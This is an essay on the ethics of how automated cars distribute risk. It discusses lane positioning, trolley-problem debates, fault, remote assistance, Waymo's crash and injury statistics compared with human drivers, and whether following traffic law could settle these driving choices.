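*Controlling Vehicle Lateral Lane Positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2014), a Google patent application, describes how an automated car could choose its position within a lane. The car identifies the objects around it and estimates when it will be alongside each one. It then chooses how much sideways distance to keep from each object based on features such as type, size and speed. It gives trucks more room than small vehicles because trucks tend to wobble. It gives motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians a lot of room because a collision with them would have more severe consequences.

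Sometimes the lane is too narrow for the car to keep all these distances, so the software gives each a weight. It can treat the distance to a pedestrian as a hard constraint, which the car may never violate, and the distance to a guard rail or another small vehicle as a soft constraint, which the car may violate within reason. If the car has a truck or bus on one side and a small car on the other, it moves from the centre of its lane towards the small car.

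Goodall presumes the purpose is to maximise overall safety, because a crash with the small car would be less severe. Dolgov and Urmson give the wobble as their reason, which concerns the likelihood of a collision rather than its severity. Either way, moving over can reduce the total risk and still leave someone worse off.

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that an automated car passes between a truck and a small car a billion times. If it stays in the centre of its lane, it hits the truck 40 times and the small car 20 times. If it moves 20 centimetres towards the small car, it hits the truck 20 times and the small car 30 times. On the 0-to-1 harm scale, a collision with the truck causes harm of 0.5 to the automated car's passengers and 0.05 to the truck driver. A collision with the small car causes harm of 0.2 to the automated car's passengers and 0.3 to the people in the small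 car.

| Expected harm per billion passes | Centre of the lane | Closer to the small car |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car's passengers | 24 | 16 |
| Truck driver | 2 | 1 |
| People in the small car | 6 | 9 |
| **Total** | **32** | **26** |

Total risk falls by almost a fifth, but the risk to the people in the small car rises by half. Most of the benefit goes to the automated car's passengers. Goodall objects that the manoeuvre transfers risk from one party to another "without anyone's consent", and calls this unfair even if it is legal. He thinks the public might accept it if the company disclosed how its software distributes risk and gave a coherent justification.

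Goodall recommends putting seven questions of Hansson's to designs like this one. They ask:

- how far the people exposed to the risk benefit from it;
- whether the distribution of risks and benefits is fair;
- whether redistribution or compensation could make it less unfair;
- how far the exposed people decide about the risk themselves;
- whether they have all the relevant information;
- whether there are any whom nobody can inform or include;
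- whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure.

The driver of the small car gains nothing from the manoeuvre. She had no say in it and doesn't know that it is happening, and a baby in her back seat couldn't be consulted in any case. The company that chose the policy benefits because its passengers are safer. The risk could be redistributed, though. The automated car could drop back for a few seconds so that it is never between the two vehicles, and its passengers would then give up a little of their own time for their safety.

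There is still some case for the manoeuvre. Human drivers also edge away from trucks, and Dolgov and Urmson say that their method can mimic human-like behaviour. If everyone follows the same practice, a person may be in the small car one day and in the middle car the next, and over a lifetime she probably gains more safety than she loses. Hansson has this kind of fair system in mind. It is less fair to someone who always drives a small car and never rides in an automated one, because she takes on the extra risk every time and gets none of the protection.

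Google pursued the idea in a follow-on patent, *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning*, which claims a method that first classifies a neighbouring vehicle as a motorcycle, a car or a truck. Patents don't show how Waymo's cars drive today, however. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* raises the harder question of whether a car should drive closer to a single cyclist to reduce the risk of hitting a car with four people in it. The cyclist is the most vulnerable person there, but the other car has more people in it.

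Lane position never involves choosing a victim, which may be why it looks purely technical. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) compares it to a bull bar, a rigid metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects the vehicle in a collision but can worsen a pedestrian's injuries. An owner who fits one has no particular victim in mind, and after a fatal crash it may be impossible to say whether the pedestrian would have survived without it. Over many crashes, however, bull bars shift harm from the vehicle to the people outside it.

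A planner that keeps slightly to one side shifts harm in the same statistical way as a bull bar, but it is much harder to spot. Anyone can see a bull bar on a parked car, whereas a regulator would need the company's software or the driving records of a great many cars to discover a 20-centimetre shift away from trucks.

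## Are these choices too rare, or too unlike human driving, to matter?

Many engineers accept that driving will always carry some risk but see little role for ethics, because cars almost never have to choose a victim. David Twohig, a specialist who has worked for Waymo, went further in August 2026. *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), published by the French motoring site Caradisiac, reports his view that the trolley problem is a myth because, in theory, an automated car can never end up unable to prevent an accident. Caradisiac questioned this claim, adding "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

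Taken literally, Twohig's reason is wrong. A car waiting at a red light with vehicles on every side cannot prevent a truck from hitting it from behind. Even Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that the company plans for "when", not "whether", one of its cars kills someone, according to The Daily Dot's *So clearly evil*. But a car can kill someone without having had a choice of victim, so her statement doesn't refute the narrower claim about dilemmas.

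In early 2015, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued in *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley* that dilemmas about whom a car should kill are relevant but overhyped. Journalists, regulators and academics had been asking him about them more often than about anything else. He hoped that incidents forcing a choice among victims would be "remarkably rare" once automated vehicles could reliably replace human drivers. In many cases, he argued, the prudent strategy is to drive carefully enough that such incidents never arise, or that the car can stop quickly if they do. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) adds that better perception and faster reactions help a car avoid a collision or make it less severe. A car, unlike a trolley, is also almost never limited to two paths.

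Even if trolley cases are very rare per mile, many could still happen each year, because people drive so much. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* cites an estimate of 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case came up once in 12 billion miles, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be about 1,000 a year. At that rate, the chance that Waymo's 200 million miles would have included even one is below 2%, so the record so far is weak evidence about how often these cases occur.

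The better reply starts from Smith's own advice. In the example of the child 12 metres ahead, the car could stop from 40 km/h but not from 50. Someone has to decide how much time passengers should give up for children who will usually not be there. Anyone who relies on careful driving to avoid dilemmas has therefore made a moral choice earlier in the trip. Sam Anthony, co-founder of a company in the field, and the psychologist Julian De Freitas concede something similar in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019). They argue that forced choices are unlikely, but that developers may teach cars to put avoiding pedestrians ahead of avoiding parked cars, and "in that sense, ethical choices would factor into programming".

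The engineers are probably right that dilemmas are rare, but a planner still makes small choices all the time. Goodall also points out that these are harder than the trolley case, which involves a single decision with known consequences. A planner has to make many decisions, and the consequences of each are uncertain.

### What can trolley cases teach?

Himmelreich, who prefers to study everyday situations, has argued that trolley cases require a combination of circumstances that cars will seldom meet. Keeling (2019) summarises the argument in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. A car is unlikely to face a dilemma when it is going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice, and if it is going fast enough to face one, it probably lacks the control to decide who gets hurt.

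This fits city speeds better than motorway speeds. A car's stopping distance grows roughly with the square of its speed, while the distance it needs to swerve grows only in proportion to its speed. The table uses the 0.2-second delay and the braking rate from the example of the child. It also assumes the car can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second every second, so moving two metres across takes 0.9 seconds of steering.

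| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to move 2 m sideways | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 16.6 m | 15.2 m | 1.4 m |
| 80 km/h | 39.7 m | 24.3 m | 15.4 m |
| 100 km/h | 60.7 m | 30.4 m | 30.3 m |

A car doing 100 km/h can't stop for an obstacle 40 metres ahead, but it can steer around it, so it still has a choice about where to go. At 50 km/h, almost any obstacle that is too close to stop for is also too close to steer around. These calculations ignore skidding and the need to straighten up afterwards, so the real gap between stopping distance and steering distance is smaller.

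Lack of knowledge is a bigger problem for trolley cases than lack of control. Jan Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, writes that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are in front of them. He was answering a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who defend dilemmas as a "laboratory of the mind" and treat the chance that a crash will kill someone as separate from the moral issue. Hölzer thinks useful legislation can't separate the two, and has to settle how much moral weight a probability has before the event and how to compare injuries of different severity. A planner needs both answers whenever it scores a maneuver for passing the cyclist.

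Keeling thinks the critics dismiss too much. He sets out four of their arguments and rejects each, although he concedes part of the third.

The first objection is that trolley cases are irrelevant because they will not happen. Keeling compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes particles that take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, but the law still predicts fairly well how real gases behave. He argues that an artificial case can similarly isolate one morally relevant feature of an action. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car could accelerate into him, which would kill him but deflect the skid and save the crowd. If harm were all that mattered, the car would be morally required to accelerate. Keeling presumes that it is permissible for the car to brake instead, which suggests that doing harm differs morally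 from allowing it.

He uses the example against a claim by De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) that avoiding harm is the main safety goal for any driver. But the example refutes only the stronger claim that nothing else matters. The comparison with gases is also limited, because ethics has no equivalent of the instruments physicists use to measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal one.

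The second argument is that real collisions differ morally from trolley cases. They involve questions of responsibility, for instance, and above all they involve risk. Keeling replies that a feature which matters in a simple case doesn't stop mattering because a real case has others as well. For risk, he uses the standard model of decisions under uncertainty, in which the car picks the action $a$ with the highest expected value:

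$$\sum_{i} cr(\omega_i)\, u(a(\omega_i))$$

Here each $\omega_i$ is a way the world might be, $cr$ is the car's degree of belief in it, and $u$ is the moral value of what happens if the car does $a$ in that world. Keeling says that trolley cases help settle $u$, and the car needs $u$ whether or not it is certain of the outcome.

An example with invented numbers shows what this leaves open. Braking for a pedestrian who may step into the road has a value of −1, for the delay, whatever she does. Carrying on has a value of 0 if she stays where she is and −1,000 if she steps out. The car should therefore brake if the probability that she steps out is above 0.1%, the ratio of 1 to 1,000. A trolley case may help to decide what belongs in the −1,000, such as whether it matters who is at fault. It can't help to set the −1, which affects the threshold just as much, because trolley cases don't involve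 delays. A case with certain outcomes also can't show whether a fleet should spread a risk over many cyclists or always impose it on the same few. Keeling's reply works as a defence of trolley cases, but they are little help with the trade-off between time and safety that most driving involves.

The third argument is that a verdict on a trolley case suggests a top-down design, which starts from explicit rules, whereas much of today's driving software is bottom-up and learns from examples. Keeling grants that this is decisive against algorithms that take a dilemma as input and return a verdict, such as Derek Leben's, which chooses the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance of survival. Such algorithms also assume that the car has accurate odds of survival for everyone involved. But an account of what makes an action right need not be a procedure for the car to follow. A utilitarian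 can believe that the best action is the one with the best results and still advise people not to calculate those results when they act. Keeling wants trolley cases to inform the discussions in which engineers, philosophers and others design the software.

Fourth, Himmelreich argues that the question is more political than moral. Keeling agrees that the design needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, since the public might agree on something immoral. Keeling seems right, and Himmelreich could accept this without changing much of his view.

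### Should anyone trust their reactions to these cases?

Keeling's motorcyclist case is persuasive only if people's reactions to such cases are reliable. Königs (2022) doubts that they are in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*. Most people refuse to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, but the psychologist Joshua Greene found that a majority accept using a switch to open a trapdoor that drops him onto the track. It is hard to see why a trapdoor should make his death more acceptable than a push.

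Philosophers have looked for decades for a principle that explains all these reactions, but no proposal has won general agreement. Königs thinks that if they found one that was also plausible in its own right, it would probably apply to automated cars too. He lists eight ways traffic differs from trolley cases, but he thinks these differences would add considerations without cancelling the principle. However, he doesn't expect anyone to find such a principle. He thinks it is more likely that the reactions respond to things that don't matter morally.

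He therefore argues that people who work on automated vehicles should discount their reactions to particular crash dilemmas and reason from more general judgements. One of his examples is that people in cars must not shift risk onto cyclists and pedestrians, who have chosen a way of travelling that is less dangerous to others. This principle bears directly on passing distances and doesn't depend on trolley dilemmas.

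To the objection that more realistic cases would produce better reactions, Königs replies that realism would mostly add risk and the unpredictable behaviour of other drivers, and that people are notoriously bad at thinking about risk. So even in everyday cases, a reaction to a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting a cyclist may be no more reliable than a reaction to the trapdoor case. Königs's argument is stronger than Keeling's, because the motorcyclist example depends on the kind of reaction Königs distrusts. Their disagreement doesn't affect Goodall's argument, which rests on the general judgement that people who impose risks on others owe them a justification.

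### Does it matter who is at fault?

On one view, a company does all that ethics requires by making sure its cars are never at fault, as when a car keeps to its lane and another driver hits it. A speaker on the motoring site Car Curious reviewed about six months of Waymo crashes, covering 45 in which someone had reported an injury or an airbag had gone off. Some were clearly not Waymo's fault, although for most of them the only account was Waymo's own.

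Goodall answers that avoiding liability is different from behaving ethically, and that a vehicle should also protect people who are at fault. Suppose a cyclist runs a red light in front of an automated car that could easily stop. If the car drove on and hit her, a court might well blame the cyclist, but few people would defend the software. The distinction already affects how planners work, since Mosaic's first filter discards only the collisions that would be the car's fault.

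Fault may still matter. Königs finds it plausible that killing someone who has broken traffic rules is more permissible than killing someone who has not. Even then, somebody has to make a moral choice about how much less protection the rule-breaker gets. It would be harsh to give any less to a nine-year-old who runs out between queuing cars, as the girl in Santa Monica did. The objection fails because fault can at most change how much weight a person's safety gets.

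### Can a person take over?

The person in the driving seat may not be ready to make an automated car's difficult decisions, although it was natural to suppose, when Goodall wrote, that they would make them. He cited a study of drivers on an empty test track, in cars that could keep their own lane. A quarter of them read while the car was driving, even with a researcher present. They could hardly have taken control with no notice, as the driver of a level 2 car must be able to do.

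A level 3 car gives some warning before the driver has to take over, but the American guidance of the time didn't say how much. Goodall estimated the time needed from American road design standards, which recommend allowing a driver 200 to 400 metres, or 7 to 14 seconds, to perceive and react to an unusual situation at 100 km/h. Radar at the time could detect hazards about 9 seconds ahead, so a car might not detect one early enough to give the longer warning. These figures are old, and the road design standards don't measure how quickly people take over from a computer. But a car doing 50 km/h reaches a child 12 metres ahead in less than a second, and no plausible improvement in drivers' attention would let them take over in time.

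Driverless taxis have since begun operating with nobody in the driver's seat, but people still help them remotely. Tangermann (2026), in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, describes the workers who help Waymo's cars when they get stuck. A remote worker may be able to help a stationary car get round an obstruction. But the planner makes a new selection several times a second, too often for anyone to ask a worker whether to pass each cyclist at 1.2 metres or 1.5.

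The objection is partly right about slow decisions that a person can see coming, such as whether to cross a double yellow line to overtake. A driver who is paying attention can make that decision and take responsibility for it. But the car's software still sets the margins it keeps the rest of the time.

### Reflexes and common sense

Goodall argues that drivers make ethical decisions more often than they notice. Someone who speeds, or who crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room, is moving risk from one person to another. Goodall is responding to the objection that people drive for years without thinking about ethics, so it may seem unfair to expect more of a machine. A driver who swerves to miss a dog, for example, doesn't stop to weigh anyone's interests.

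A stronger reply is that engineers decide in advance how the car will respond, while a human driver reacts by reflex. People forgive a driver's bad reflex because she had no time to think, but the engineers had months and could consult lawyers, regulators and cyclists. The car's abilities are another reason to expect more of it. *Goodness behind a wheel*, published in September 2026, notes that automated vehicles react faster and process more data than people, so they can potentially pursue ethical goals more consistently.

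In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, De Freitas, Censi, Smith and colleagues (2021) propose replacing dilemmas with tests of common sense. Examiners presume that people have common sense, so someone who passes a driving test gets the benefit of the doubt in situations the test didn't cover. Automated vehicles don't get that presumption, and the researchers think they probably shouldn't. The new tests would keep the diagnostic purpose of dilemmas but substantially change their premises, and would be part of testing whether a vehicle follows the rules of the road. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas*, the researchers want driving to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable (SPRUCE).

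Recent failures show why such tests would be useful. In an opinion piece for CTech, Igal Raichelgauz of Autobrains, an automated-driving vendor, points to two recalls in 2026, each covering about 3,800 Waymo vehicles. The cars in one recall could drive on into flooded roads, and those in the other could enter closed construction zones on freeways. He calls common sense one of the defining challenges for automated driving.

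Everyone agrees that a car should not drive into a flood, but people disagree about how long it should wait behind a cyclist. Waiting is safe and predictable, but after a few minutes it may no longer be reasonable, or comfortable for the cyclist. The SPRUCE criteria then conflict, and whoever writes the test has to decide how close a pass is acceptable. Common-sense tests look much better than dilemmas for finding bad driving, but they still leave part of the moral choice to the people who write them.

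Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, also focus on everyday traffic rather than dilemmas. Phronesis is Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, which in driving they take to mean making decisions that suit the context and draw on experience. They want automated vehicles to duplicate drivers who have this wisdom, at least in specific contexts. They recognise that training a car to imitate people is not enough, because engineers would still lack an ethical framework to guide them; someone still has to decide which drivers are worth copying.

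### What if machines cannot make moral decisions?

Hubert Etienne opposes all automated ethical decisions and would leave such decisions to human drivers. According to Rigley's summary in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (2022), Etienne argues that automated systems are not moral agents, so the chain of moral responsibility breaks down when they apply ethical decisions.

A related worry is that a machine has no feelings. Quartz's *The problem with the trolley problem* describes a trolley driver who climbs out of the wreckage, says he did the right thing and gets on with his life. Most people would think him a monster, and an automated car may seem like him, though the article calls that conclusion too quick. Remorse shows something about a driver's character, but a cyclist has more reason to care how much room the car leaves her.

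Even if Etienne is right that no machine can make a moral decision, Goodall's argument still holds, because it doesn't require the car to be a moral agent. An airbag isn't a moral agent either, but Smith counts airbags among the technologies that necessarily involve safety trade-offs, and the people who design them can be asked to defend those trade-offs. Likewise, a cyclist who wants to know why automated cars pass her at 1.2 metres can ask the company responsible for them.

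The objection counts against the more ambitious hope of building a car that reasons about morality for itself, but it strengthens the demand that designers explain their choices, because it means only they can.

Etienne's remedy is not available in a car without a driver. The worry about responsibility is more serious for learned systems, where perhaps nobody chose 1.2 metres. But the company can measure how closely its cars pass cyclists before it puts them on the road, and change the training if the distance is too small. It is also responsible for failing to measure this distance if it never does so.

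## Does a lower overall crash rate make the question unnecessary?

Working out how a planner should divide risk takes time, which could delay the launch of automated vehicles. If these vehicles are safer than human drivers, people will die during the delay in crashes that an earlier launch would have prevented. Goodall calls this indirect harm "perhaps the strongest argument" against research into the ethics of automated vehicles.

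Part of his answer in 2014 was that nobody had yet shown automated vehicles to be safer. That was true then, but it is now largely out of date for one company's cars.

### How many miles would prove it?

In *Driving at Perfection* (2012), Bryant Walker Smith had estimated how far Google's cars would need to drive to show that they were safer. If an automated car crashes as often as a human driver, once every $r$ miles on average, its chance of covering $m$ miles without a crash is $e^{-m/r}$. For 99% confidence that the car is safer, that chance has to fall to 1%:

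$$e^{-m/r} = 0.01, \quad \text{so} \quad m = r \ln 100 \approx 4.6\,r$$

American vehicles crashed about once every 158,000 miles in 2009, so an automated car would need to drive about 725,000 miles without a crash to show a lower crash rate. Vehicles were in fatal crashes only about once every 65 million miles, so showing a lower rate of fatal crashes would take 300 million miles without one. When Smith wrote, Google's cars had reportedly driven 1,000 miles without human intervention.

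Google's project later became Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The formula for crash-free driving no longer applies because the cars have had many crashes, but the distance is long enough to compare most crash rates directly.

Fatal crashes are still too rare for this. By July 2026, driverless Waymos had been in two, which the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin describes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. In San Francisco, a driver doing about 98 mph set off a seven-car chain reaction that killed someone in another vehicle and hit an empty Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a hit-and-run driver then killed the motorcyclist. Slotkin says the Waymo was not at fault in either.

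At the 2009 national rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about four fatal crashes. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about one time in five, so Waymo's record of two isn't enough to show that its cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes. Showing that with 99% confidence would take roughly 550 million miles without a third fatal crash, and the death in Dallas in August probably counts as a third. These figures are rough because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) raised the same problem when the total was 96 million miles, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to report on deaths separately.

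### The record on injuries

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million driverless miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists. Trent Victor, a co-author, is Waymo's director of safety science.

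Waymo now applies the same method to all 271.3 million miles. The human benchmark comes from police crash records for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. The company leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. On this basis, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about 183. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo.

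*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found similar results. It used the reports that companies must file with the regulator and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The institute's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports that injury crashes were 81% lower, close to the company's own figure of 82%. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

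This evidence covers only one company's driving on city streets. Other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The human benchmark also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, and a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would probably show a smaller safety gain.

### Who gains?

The overall crash rate does not show how the safety gain is divided among people, which matters if engineers owe a justification to each person they put at risk. Waymo's figures for injury crashes partly show how it is divided.

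| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

The Waymo counts for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are small, but chance can't explain the differences. Eight motorcycle crashes could occur with a long-run average as high as about 16, which would still be more than 60% below the human figure.

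Rear-end crashes improved least and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. They matter here because a car that brakes early and often could protect pedestrians at the expense of the people behind it. Everyone still gains, but the drivers behind gain less. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than they ran into the back of human-driven cars, while Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often.

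*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found the same imbalance across all operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front only about once for every eight times one hit them from behind. The ratio for human drivers is one to one. When the dominant operator was excluded, the driverless cars' ratio was similar but very uncertain. Jang's method compares types of crash without using mileage, so it can't show whether the other companies' cars crash more or less often than people do.

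Injuries to occupants are harder to assess because the federal reports give only the worst injury in a crash, not who suffered it, but airbag deployments can be used as a substitute. Airbags deployed in a Waymo 0.05 times per million miles, compared with 1.06 for a human-driven car, a reduction of 95%. Crashes in which airbags deployed in any vehicle occurred 0.29 times per million miles for Waymo, compared with 1.61 for human-driven cars. Subtracting the first pair of rates from the second gives the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed only in another vehicle. This was 0.24 per million miles for Waymo and 0.55 for human-driven cars, a reduction of about 55%.

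Waymo's passengers seem to gain considerably more than the people in other vehicles. This doesn't show that the software favours passengers, because rear-end collisions could explain some of the gap. In these collisions, the airbags usually go off in the car behind, and Waymos are now mostly in front. But the gap is large enough that a regulator might reasonably ask how much of it comes from the way the cars drive.

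Empty cars also make the injury figures harder to interpret. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with nobody aboard. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those with a driverless car, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. The comparison is more reliable for cyclists, because whether the car is empty makes no difference to them.

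### Fewer victims, but different ones

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, explained in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think* (2013) why a lower total might not settle the matter. Road crashes then killed about 32,000 Americans a year. If automated cars halved that number, they might do it by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 who would otherwise have lived. In another scenario, they save all 32,000 but kill 31,000 others. Lin thinks people would be much slower to accept that result, even though it means 1,000 fewer deaths. Society could require two or three lives saved for each new death, but he sees no principle that would justify a particular ratio.

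Waymo's record is far from Lin's extreme case. Even if all 183 of its injury crashes hurt people whom human drivers would not have hurt, its cars would have avoided all 1,024 injury crashes that human drivers would have had, more than five for each new one. For pedestrians, the ratio would be at least 13 to 1.

Lin also gives a defence of the trade. Most people who die on the roads are victims of bad luck, so replacing them with a smaller number of equally unlucky people need not violate anyone's rights. This is persuasive as long as chance determines who the new victims are. If they are mostly cyclists, or mostly people in small cars, the defence fails because the change has singled out a group.

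Goodall says that society might reject an overall improvement in safety if deaths in vehicles fell but deaths among cyclists rose. Earlier safety technologies have had similarly uneven effects. Early airbags saved lives overall, but Slotkin notes that they could kill people in low-speed crashes, most often children and small adults. According to Smith, antilock brakes without electronic stability control reduced the risk of a fatal collision for people outside the car but may have increased it for those inside.

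Waymo's injury data show no such pattern. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are all injured far less often than they would be with human drivers, so the worry about cyclists was wrong for these cars, at least for injuries. But these categories are broad enough to hide a higher risk to a smaller group. If 2 of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes involved wheelchair users and Waymo's cars hit 4, the total for pedestrians could still be 7, and no published figure would show the problem. The data could also hide a higher risk to children, or to people in the small cars that an automated vehicle might edge towards when it passes a truck.

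Goodall also replies that people don't judge risks by counting deaths. Relative to the probabilities, they fear nuclear meltdowns too much and traffic too little, so they may refuse a net gain that comes with a particularly frightening risk. This prediction is plausible, but exaggerated fear is a poor reason to give up 841 avoided injury crashes. Goodall is more convincing on the practical point that, if safety is the goal, the vehicles have to behave acceptably because the public won't trust them otherwise.

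### Slotkin's case for moving faster

Slotkin argues that people demand perfection from automated cars while accepting the many deaths that human drivers cause, and that more people die because this double standard delays the cars. He thinks it arises partly because nearly all drivers believe they are better than average, so they compare an automated car with an unrealistically good human driver.

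Slotkin's main example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Traffic lights went out across a third of the city, and some Waymos stopped at dark intersections to wait for confirmation from remote staff, who couldn't keep up with the requests. Videos of the stranded cars made the local news. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections without a crash. He points out that about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day, and that this didn't make the news.

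He still takes the public's fears seriously. He wants companies to treat feeling safe as part of safety, and to admit mistakes openly, as some hospitals have learned to do. He also wants the federal government to make every operator report its crashes per mile and by location. That would supply the data that Teoh and colleagues lacked, but it wouldn't show who bears the risk unless the reports also recorded who was hurt.

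One of Slotkin's examples supports Goodall's practical point. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver threw a woman into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car ran her over, failed to detect her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over, which it was programmed to do after a collision. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. California suspended its driverless permits, and General Motors eventually closed the company. The concealment caused much of the damage to Cruise, but the dragging itself followed from someone's decision that a car should pull over after hitting a person. Neglecting such decisions can delay automation more than examining them would.

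The case for rapid deployment also depends on what the cars replace. Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) objects to framing the choice as one between automated cars and the current number of deaths. Slotkin himself describes how Helsinki went a year without a road death after lowering its speed limits over decades. Waymo answers that a city can both slow its streets and adopt automated cars. That is true, and slower streets would also make Waymo's own cars safer.

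### Whether to deploy and how to drive

The argument from overall benefits is strongest when used against delaying deployment. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about 3.1 fewer than human drivers would have over the same distance. Suppose a company delays a fleet that would drive 10 million miles a month so that it can refine the software and prevent a tenth of the remaining injury crashes. Each month of delay results in about 31 additional injury crashes. Once the fleet is running, the refinement prevents 0.67 injury crashes a month, so it needs almost four years to make up for one month's delay.

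But the company can usually launch the fleet and refine the software afterwards. When regulators learned that airbags were killing children, they let manufacturers reduce the force instead of banning airbags, and by 1998 the new designs had reached most cars. Saving many adults was a good reason to keep airbags, but not to keep the old force.

Deciding whether to deploy automated cars requires comparing them with the drivers they would replace, while deciding how they should drive requires comparing different settings on the same cars. In the Santa Monica crash, Waymo's estimate that a human driver would have hit the girl harder is relevant to whether the cars should be deployed, and Koopman's point that the car could have approached the school differently is relevant to how they should drive.

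The nine injury crashes with cyclists can be read in the same way. Human drivers would have had 65, which is a good reason to let Waymo's cars onto the road. But if leaving cyclists 30 centimetres more room would have prevented three of the nine, the people hurt in those three could still ask why the cars didn't do it, and the 56 crashes avoided wouldn't answer their question. Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI* quotes a suggestion from Lin that whoever introduces a new risk should bear most of it, which would favour the wider pass even if it delayed the passengers a little.

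The two decisions overlap when a setting leaves some group worse off than human drivers would. A company that found its cars were hitting more wheelchair users than human drivers do could not defend itself by citing a lower total for pedestrians. If it couldn't correct the problem quickly, it would have a reason to restrict where the cars drive until it could, even if that left everyone else somewhat worse off.

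## Would obeying traffic law settle the choices?

In *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, Patrick Lin imagines a small tree branch sticking out into a highway with a double yellow line and no oncoming traffic. A human driver would drift into the opposite lane to go round it. Lin's automated car never crosses a double yellow line, so it stops, and the driver behind runs into it. In Goodall's retelling, the car waits until somebody clears the branch, which might take days on a quiet road.

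The example is a reply to the view that engineers can avoid moral decisions by programming cars to obey the law. That view is attractive because companies have to obey the law anyway, and because elected legislators wrote it, which would address Himmelreich's worry about engineers settling these questions by themselves. Goodall accepts that the problem would be solved if laws covered the vast majority of situations in terms a computer could use, but he thinks current law is nowhere near that.

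In *Leming v. State* (2016), a judge of the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals wrote that a driver may leave the lane to some degree to avoid "an unexpected fallen branch", the kind of obstacle in Lin's example. Only four of the nine judges backed that part of the opinion. The case was also about a man weaving on a road with two lanes in each direction, so it doesn't settle what a driver may do at a double yellow line. Still, it shows that a legal rule can have exceptions that its wording doesn't list, and a programmer who copies the wording will miss them.

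### What counts as safe?

The Texas rule, which dates from 1947, requires drivers to stay in a single lane "as nearly as practical" and lets them leave it only if they can do so safely. The four judges in *Leming* treated these as separate duties, so pointless swerving was an offence even if it endangered nobody. In *State v. Hardin* (2022), the same court decided by six votes to three that leaving the lane is an offence only when it is unsafe. The presiding judge, Sharon Keller, objected in her dissent that a car could then legally straddle two lanes for ten minutes. Judges still disagreed about what the rule forbade after 75 years, and an engineer who followed *Leming* would have written stricter software than one who followed *Hardin*.

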